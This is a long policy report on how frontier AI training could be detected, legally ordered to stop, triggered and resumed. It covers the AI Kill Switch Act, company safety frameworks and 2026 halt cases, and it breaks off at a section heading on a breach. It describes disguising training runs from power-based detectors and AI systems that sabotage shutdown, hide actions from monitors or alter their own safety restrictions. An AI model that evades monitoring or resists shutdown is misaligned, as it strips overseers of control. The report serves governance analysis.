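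A meter on a data centre's power supply could detect a training run without a probe on every chip. In most large runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that found at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator could try to hide the rhythm by varying the work in each step, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs from a day of data. In small-scale training, this disguise required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute.

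These power readings came from a simulation in which one job used 90% of the power for AI work. A smaller training run alongside a lot of inference might be harder to detect, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. The next step should be a trial at a working data centre, with one team running hidden training and another trying to find it. It could start long before chips with built-in controls are ready.

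Inference-only chips, which cannot train models efficiently, would make detection less important. Barnett and colleagues rate them as medium, higher than other on-chip controls. But they would not affect the general-purpose chips already in use, and they would still allow most automated AI research.

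## Who could legally order a halt?

As of December 2026, no official in the United States or the European Union has clear legal power to order a company to stop training a model. Officials have more power over finished models. They can sometimes stop the use of a model, by ending inference or cutting off its users, or block its release, which keeps it from customers but lets its developer keep using it. A government with only those two powers could not stop a company from training ever stronger models for its own staff, including models that do AI research.

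| Power | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model in use | No AI-specific law; the Commerce Department has used export law | National authorities can recall AI systems; the Commission can recall general-purpose models | Regulators can suspend a public service |
| Block a release | Informal review without a statute | The Commission can keep a general-purpose model off the market | Regulators assess public services before launch |
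| Stop training | No clear power | No clear power | No explicit power in the AI rules |

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in seven. Three of the seven apply to an AI system in operation, four apply to a service or its use, and none applies to training.

No American AI law in the survey lets officials halt a running system, so the Commerce Department used export law when it cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. State laws in California and New York require developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls, but give nobody the power to stop the model.

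The US government has more control over model releases in practice than in law. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government access to new models before release, but expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. OpenAI nevertheless delayed a model that month at the government's request. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A company that ignored it might not break any AI law, but would risk an export order like the one Anthropic received.

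The European Commission has clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a developer that refuses. The fine can be up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can order the recall of dangerous AI systems, which can include disabling them. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also call for a stop button or something similar, but Perez points out that no public authority may press it.

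None of this clearly applies to a training run, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission might try to keep a developer's existing models out of Europe until the developer stopped training new ones. But a court could well object that the risk has to come from the model the Commission is restricting.

In China, regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its violations are serious or its provider refuses to correct them. The rules don't cover research that a company has not offered to the public. That gap probably matters less in China than it would elsewhere, because a Chinese developer would find it hard to refuse a direct instruction from the central government.

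### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

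A company is covered if it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of compute to develop, offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The phrase "such technology" is ambiguous. If it means each model separately, the bill would not cover the newest models, because a model released in June 2026 had no revenue in 2025. It also would not cover models that a company keeps for its own staff. If the phrase means large AI systems in general, a company that qualifies through its older models might have to be able to shut down all of its large models, released or not. The Secretary could settle the question when updating the definitions, which the bill would require within 90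 days of becoming law. On either reading, a lab that trained powerful models without selling anything would not be covered unless the new definitions included it.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

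The bill's list of actions does not mention training. A government lawyer could argue that an order might cover it anyway, because the bill says an order "may include" the listed actions and does not define "shut down". A company would reply that the bill calls its measures "deployment corrections" and that training is not deployment. A court would have to decide, and the training run would either continue or sit idle in the meantime.

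### What permits an order, and who reviews it?

The Secretary could give an order only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
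- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens in structured testing, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. The exception makes sense for ordinary tests, because testers often try to provoke this behaviour and would have less reason to look for it if finding it could lead to a shutdown.

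The exception is a problem when a test gets out of control. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses both the Hugging Face breach and the weaknesses of Anthropic's models. The breach began in an internal OpenAI test, so OpenAI could claim the exception. The government could answer that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached another company's computers. That seems the better argument, but the bill doesn't settle the question. In Anthropic's case, the government pointed to a way round the models' safeguards. That alone matches none of the four kinds of incident, so the bill would probably not have authorised the order that its sponsors call awkward.

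After an incident, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The company reports the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. The Secretary, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Secretary finds that a covered incident has occurred, the order must be proportionate to it.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and activity records, and warns users where it can. Officials then check that it has complied, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
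4. The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
5. The Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the petition fails.
6. The company can ask the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit to review the order, as long as it files within 60 days of the order.

The company's first appeal goes to the official who gave the order, so the court is the only independent check. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, no end date for the order and no conditions for lifting it. A company could also lawfully wait two weeks before reporting an incident, which is slow for an emergency power, although officials could act sooner if they heard about it some other way.

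Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the maximum daily fine, a company with $500 million in annual AI revenue would owe a year's worth in 25 days, while a company with $50 billion would owe less than 15% of its revenue after a full year. The largest developers might therefore pay the fine and continue, though the Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the order.

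### Three broader bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Power over releases | Power over training | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
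| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Not listed | Introduced in the House |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce could block a release | Limits on growth in capabilities or on inputs to development | Discussion draft, not introduced |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval | No direct limits on pace | Introduced in the Senate |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Government could block dangerous models | No direct limits on pace | House proposal, not passed |

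The SAFE AI Act comes closest to granting a power over training. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so CAISI could presumably cap it. The wording also seems to cover the AI Futures Project's proposal to split a company's compute. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would also, in effect, let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

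Limits of this kind pace development, but CAISI could try to turn them into a halt by allowing no growth at all. Developers would argue that a power to set limits does not include a power to stop everything. Congress could prevent that dispute by saying in the statute whether a limit may be zero.

The SAFE AI Act would also give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these as a "targeted" authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That authority is better suited to stopping one reckless project than to halting all frontier training, where the danger might come from models that nobody has finished yet. But government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so the bill would at least cover models that developers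 don't release.

The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, CAISI might not be able to limit growth until the middle of 2028.

The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal review of releases into a licensing system. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. It could still aid a halt by showing the government which companies are training large models. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the July version covered any company that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post on that version, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency authority.

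None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their draft text on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to releases carried by Targeted News Service. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The next Congress may be more receptive to the three broader proposals, all of which Democrats lead. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A law that lets officials stop training would therefore need Republican support, which so far only the SAFE AI Act and the Kill Switch Act have.

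### Could older laws reach a training run?

A president who wanted to stop a training run tomorrow would have to stretch a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. Export law covers sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States. The June order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models. A similar order about a model in training could take foreign engineers off the project, which might delay it badly. But the remaining staff could lawfully continue, using chips the company already had. Perez notes that export controls govern who can acquire processors, not how their owners use them.

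Three emergency laws offer other partial routes:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act deals with threats that come largely from abroad, and mainly reaches transactions with a foreign interest. It might stop a Chinese company from renting American chips, but it is a poor fit for an American company training on its own.
- The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. A president might try to reserve data centres for government work, leaving fewer chips for training. Congress wrote the law to secure supplies for national defence, so using it to keep a company from making something would invite a challenge.
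- The Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities in a war or under a threat of war. That might cover a data centre's internet connection, but cutting the connection would not stop training inside.

Courts may be sceptical of all three. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. More recently it has required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic importance, and the power to halt frontier AI would surely be one.

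Agencies can also act against a developer, but only if it has broken some other law. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. Such cases usually take months or years.

A company might still obey a legally doubtful order, as Anthropic did in June while contesting the reasons for it. But a halt that depends on companies choosing not to sue is fragile, especially if some obey and a rival goes to court. Clear legal authority is among the easier parts of readiness to establish, and it could also set limits that an improvised order would lack.

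### What would a halt law have to settle?

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes a legal problem look like an engineering one. A law has to specify what must be stoppable, who may stop it, what evidence they need and whose expertise counts. It also has to specify who is responsible if the stop fails, comes late or was a mistake. Perez writes about AI agents already at work, but a halt to training raises the same questions.

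The technical duty could be modeled on California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down the training run as well as the finished model and any versions under their control. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to have a shutdown capability. Adding the training run to the Kill Switch Act's list would take only a few words and would close that act's most obvious gap.

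If only developers had a duty to halt, the government would depend on their cooperation. Perez names six places where someone could stop an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. No law in the survey covers the servers, chips or power. Those places matter most for stopping a training run against the developer's wishes, so a cloud provider or data-centre operator would need to know whether it had to obey a government order. Perez proposes an emergency power over this infrastructure.

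Past incidents suggest that unclear authority is a common reason why nobody stops a harmful system. Perez used two language models to classify reports of AI harm and kept 1,213 reports for analysis. In 972 cases (80%), nothing stopped the system. A stop had been possible in 632 of those cases. In 506 of the 632, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use.

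These figures are weak evidence about frontier training. The two language models agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible, and Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention. The pattern reversed for autonomous systems, where technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases, but 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots. A sensible halt law for frontier AI would therefore both require a working means of stopping and give someone the authority to use it.

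Officials also need a right to see the evidence. The Kill Switch Act would let them issue subpoenas and inspect sites, but it relies heavily on companies to report incidents. Perez wants regulators and independent evaluators to have enforceable access, and warns that a capable AI agent could corrupt the records on which officials base their decision. To halt training, officials would need access during the run, since a report on the finished model would come too late.

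Access is of little use without people who can interpret what they see. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consult two other senior officials, neither of whom is required to have expertise in AI models. The SAFE AI Act would do better, because its government evaluators would already be working inside the companies. A law could also require the Secretary to consult the developer's safety staff and at least one independent expert, within hours if necessary, without giving any of them a veto.

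Liability is the least developed part of these proposals. The Kill Switch Act would punish a company that disobeys, but it doesn't say who pays if a shutdown breaks a hospital's computer system, or if the government orders a shutdown by mistake. A company that fears lawsuits from its customers has a reason to delay complying, so a law should protect companies that obey in good faith, but not those whose stop mechanism fails because nobody maintained or tested it.

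Compensation for a wrongful order is harder to design. Without it, a developer could lose months of work to an official's mistake, but the prospect of paying full compensation might make officials hesitate to halt a dangerous run. A legislature could cover direct costs, such as idle chips and staff, and exclude the profits the developer hoped to make from the model. Those direct costs would be fairly easy to measure, since a developer can save a run and resume it later.

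## What would set off a halt, and what would end it?

A halt law has to specify what allows or requires a halt order, and what lets developers resume development. Existing proposals and company policies use four kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses | How people could game or dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | A training run passes 10²⁴ FLOP | Large runs, before they finish | Better algorithms and small runs that improve existing models | Split a run, or argue about which calculations count |
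| Capability | A model could replace a company's researchers | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that nobody tests for | Train the model to pass, or argue about the test |
| Incident | A model hides its actions from a monitor | Failures that no test foresaw | Dangers whose first sign is a catastrophe | Keep quiet, or call it a controlled test |
| Judgement | A named official decides that the risk is too high | Warning signs that no rule lists | Dangers the official doesn't understand | Lobby or replace the official |

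Compute is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer can work out the size of a run before starting it. But a fixed limit does not account for better algorithms. Anthropic tried to partly address this in 2024 by committing to run full tests whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after training, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra compute. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, effective compute grows fourfold in less than eight months, while compute alone takes 15 months. But this measure requires someone to estimate algorithmic progress, and the published estimates differ enormously.

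A capability trigger measures the danger more directly but is harder to define. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is crossed if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year brings a 9-fold gain in effective compute, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it decided that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A company could therefore hand much of its research to AI without meeting the speed test, as long as the pace of progress stayed the same.

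Tests also miss failures that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways when staff used it. The company's existing tests had not caught these failures, so it suspended access and wrote new tests.

An incident trigger can catch such surprises, which is one reason to include incidents in a law, as the AI Kill Switch Act does. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms from its AI monitor works the same way on a smaller scale. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It relies partly on models' written reasoning, which does not always reflect their goals accurately, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out. A government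 also usually depends on companies to report incidents, and companies have reasons to keep quiet.

Someone's judgement can trigger a halt in cases the other triggers leave out. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve. But a chief executive is also responsible for revenue, and a government official may answer to a minister who wants to win the AI race, so either may be reluctant to call a halt.

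### "Coordinated pausing"

An early design for a capability trigger dates from 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that one model's failure should stop work at every frontier developer. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

1. A developer or an outside auditor tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop new biological weapons.
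2. If the model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. A third party should probably oversee this work.
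5. Developers resume only when they reach a set safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett leave open the difficult questions of how dangerous a capability has to be to trigger a pause and which models count as "similar". They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this was easy to agree with because respondents did not have to say what "sufficiently" meant.

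The scheme comes in four versions:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Agreement between developers | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
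| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept. In the long run they want a legal requirement, because a company can break a contract and pay the penalty.

An agreement between developers to halt may also be illegal. Competitors who agree to stop making a product can look like a cartel, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty and the US Sherman Act forbid agreements that restrict competition. American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer make its own commitment without discussing it with the others, and that an auditor pass on test results so that rivals don't have to discuss pausing. Governments could also grant an exemption. A legal requirement to halt would largely avoid the problem,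 since developers would be obeying a regulator instead of making a deal with each other.

Developers could also abuse the scheme by reporting false dangers. A company in the lead might do this to hold others back, and a company that had fallen behind might do it to catch up. Open testing and whistleblower protection would make false reports riskier to file. An independent auditor would also help, provided no developer could choose the auditor who tests its rivals.

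### What have companies promised?

Anthropic's original policy, also from 2023, came close to the second step of this scheme. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it matched each level of capability with safeguards the company had to have in place. The policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Some employees put it more strongly. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls hearing from them more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast.

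Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models past its threshold for automated research:

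- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safety measures are at least as good.

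Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which may be the most dangerous situation. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". The argument against one company stopping alone is reasonable, but it means no one can rely on this policy to start an industry-wide halt.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", although he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He instead wants laws that slow development, including a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. His opposition to a pause is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that the world would benefit from being able to stop temporarily. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the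 release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models.

OpenAI's promise to stop at its "critical" level was firmer, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it did not mention withdrawing models already in use. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. It paused some work and tightened its safeguards, but continued other Astra training. It also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The uncertainty mattered because OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had reached the level at which it had promised to stop.

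Google DeepMind made its framework vaguer between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to justify releasing a model by comparing the model's risks with those of competitors' models.

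Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, including whether a company had a clear policy of stopping when its safeguards were not good enough. On that criterion, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, with only 50% each, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Anthropic's score was for the promise it later removed. Meta would stop only for a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model also posed would not count. xAI said it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

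The scores cover published documents, so a company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests. Companies also have a legal reason to be vague, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, and vague commitments are harder to violate. A law that set the conditions for a halt would remove that incentive.

### How many halts would be mistaken?

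Even a precise trigger produces false alarms. Suppose that developers carry out 1,000 large training runs and that 1% of them would produce a dangerous model. A test catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would halt 9 of the 10 dangerous runs and about 50 of the 990 safe ones, so about 85% of halts would be mistaken.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates. The table shows how the result changes.

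| Dangerous runs | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct halts | Mistaken halts | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |
| 1% | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 49.5 | 83% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 52% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 0.9 | 50 | 98% |

Catching more of the dangerous runs hardly changes the share of halts that are mistaken, because the mistaken ones come mostly from the large number of safe runs. Reducing false alarms lowers that share much more.

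With 50 large runs a year, the test in the first row would raise about three alarms a year. If each alarm stopped every developer for a month, as coordinated pausing might, frontier training would stop for almost a quarter of the time. More likely than not, the first four halts would also all be mistaken. Alaga and Schuett worry that people would then stop taking warnings seriously. A correct halt might not restore their trust, because if it prevented a disaster, it would look much like a false alarm.

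Halting on every alarm can be justified even when most halts are mistaken. In the first row there are 5.5 mistaken halts for every correct one, so the policy prevents more harm than it causes if a correct halt prevents more than 5.5 times the harm that a mistaken one causes. That is probably true of pausing a single run for a day, but it is much less certain for a worldwide halt that lasts months.

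People can reduce mistaken halts by reviewing each alarm. If reviewers confirm 90% of the genuine alarms and reject 90% of the false ones, there are about 8 correct halts and 5 mistaken ones. However, almost two of the ten dangerous runs now go ahead instead of one. If commercial pressure leads reviewers to dismiss half of the genuine alarms, more than five go ahead.

Automatic triggers therefore suit short pauses of one run or one company, much as stock exchanges briefly suspend trading when prices fall too far. People should decide whether to extend a pause or apply it to everyone. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is useful here because the pause takes effect unless somebody can justify continuing. A government could use the same default and require officials to confirm or lift the pause within days.

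### How does a halt end?

The simplest rule is a fixed expiry date. Anthropic has adopted one for a narrow restriction. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a legal version. A fixed date makes it harder for officials to keep a halt going for political reasons. But the halt ends even if nobody has learned anything, and developers can just wait it out. An expiry date that officials can extend by giving published reasons would avoid some of these problems.

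A halt could instead last until developers produce an acceptable safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is low enough. A developer might argue that the model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a higher standard for restarting than for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. This would keep development from repeatedly stopping and starting when a model is near the threshold.

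Someone would still have to decide whether to accept a developer's safety case. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should probably judge. It also warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind a safety case, and could manipulate the evidence. An outside judge would therefore need the developer's report, access to the model, and the ability to repeat important tests.

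A halt could also end by vote. Alaga and Schuett consider letting the participating developers vote on when to resume, but note that this may break antitrust law. It would also leave the decision to companies that lose money every day they wait. A vote by a legislature or by the countries in a treaty would have more legitimacy. But if every country had a veto, a single country could prolong the halt to protect its own position, and if a simple majority were enough, the countries most worried about safety could be outvoted.

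The strictest condition for ending a halt is a broad scientific consensus that development can safely continue. This protects against one company persuading a single judge, but scientists may never agree, and someone has to decide whose opinion counts. Carlsmith's reasoning about the downsides of delay implies that a halt should end sooner, when another month of waiting would no longer reduce the total risk, even if some risk from AI remains.

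### Repeated checks or one long stop?

Carlsmith would rather have a check at each new level of capability. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before moving up a level, and the same restrictions would apply again at the next one. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers solve the safety problem and after which the race resumes. He calls refusing permission "red-lighting" and granting it "green-lighting", and argues that a workable system needs both. The standards could also change. For example, regulators might accept more risk from a careful developer if unapproved projects were catching up.

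His main reason is that he doubts a stop could last for decades. Too many groups may become able to build dangerous AI, a new government might leave the agreement, and research on algorithms is hard to restrict. If time is limited, he wants safety researchers to spend it working with real AI systems, including AI that does safety research. He also expects governments to be more willing to join a system that offers a way forward.

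People who favour a long stop doubt that anyone could run these checks well enough. Those who are very pessimistic about making current kinds of AI safe see little value in more research on them, and some fear that the research would produce more dangerous systems. They would either give up on advanced AI or find ways to enhance human abilities before building it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough because the driver cannot see the edge. Carlsmith himself accepts that a complete stop might be worthwhile if anything more flexible were too complicated at first.

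Repeated checks and a long stop both become less reliable with time. If five successive levels are dangerous and a check has a 90% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all five is only 59%. If there is a 10% chance each year that a major country abandons a long stop, the chance that the stop lasts ten years is 35%. The choice depends largely on whether people trust the tests more than the agreement. A long stop would be better if models could easily deceive the safety tests, and repeated checks would be better if the tests improved quickly or governments could not enforce a stop for long.

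A long pause would also need checks when it ended. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers may keep improving their algorithms during a pause and then combine them with far more compute, causing a sudden jump in capability. Regulators could reduce this danger by raising the compute limit in small steps and testing the new models before each increase.

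## What happened when frontier AI work was stopped?

No government has ordered a halt to frontier training, but in 2026 the US government and OpenAI each stopped some frontier AI work at short notice.

| Case | Who decided, and on what authority | What stopped | What continued | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The Commerce Department, under export law | All customers' access to both models | Anthropic's other models | 18 days |
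| OpenAI's research computers, July | OpenAI, over its own work | Model runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Other research | Different for each job |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, announced in August | OpenAI, over its own work | This kind of training for the latest models meant for release | Some other training | Two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | OpenAI, over its own work | Training, evaluation and use with tools | Less capable models | At most 11 days |

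### The order to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer the models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

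The order took effect this quickly partly because Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the public consultation required for a new rule. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. Anthropic could also cut customers off by itself, because they used the models through its own service. A similar letter about a model with published weights would have achieved very little.

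The effect was broader than the wording, because Americans also lost access. A government that wants to stop one activity but not another needs to know beforehand whether the company can separate them.

The two sides disagreed about whether the order was necessary. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter, which Reuters obtained, warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a more specific reason. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix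 the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order only after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow way round the safeguards, which exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about these before Fable's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too. The government did not publish its letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published it on 16 June, four days after the models had gone offline.

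### Was the order legal?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal basis plausible. How plausible depends on what exactly the government was controlling:

- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so this control would reach only Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the problem.
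- Some of the models' answers might also count. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes instructions for a cyberattack.
- Any use of the models by a foreigner is the most doubtful case. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

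Anthropic's description of the order matches the third reading. Rozenshtein says that to justify a ban that broad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. Anthropic complied before any court could consider the question.

The order's lack of standards was a bigger problem than its legal basis. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. The order also raised fears of favouritism, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities and the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary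 decisions.

Commerce restored access in stages, first letting Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Without a published standard, other developers could learn little from the episode about what would lead to a similar order or get one lifted.

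### The Hugging Face breach

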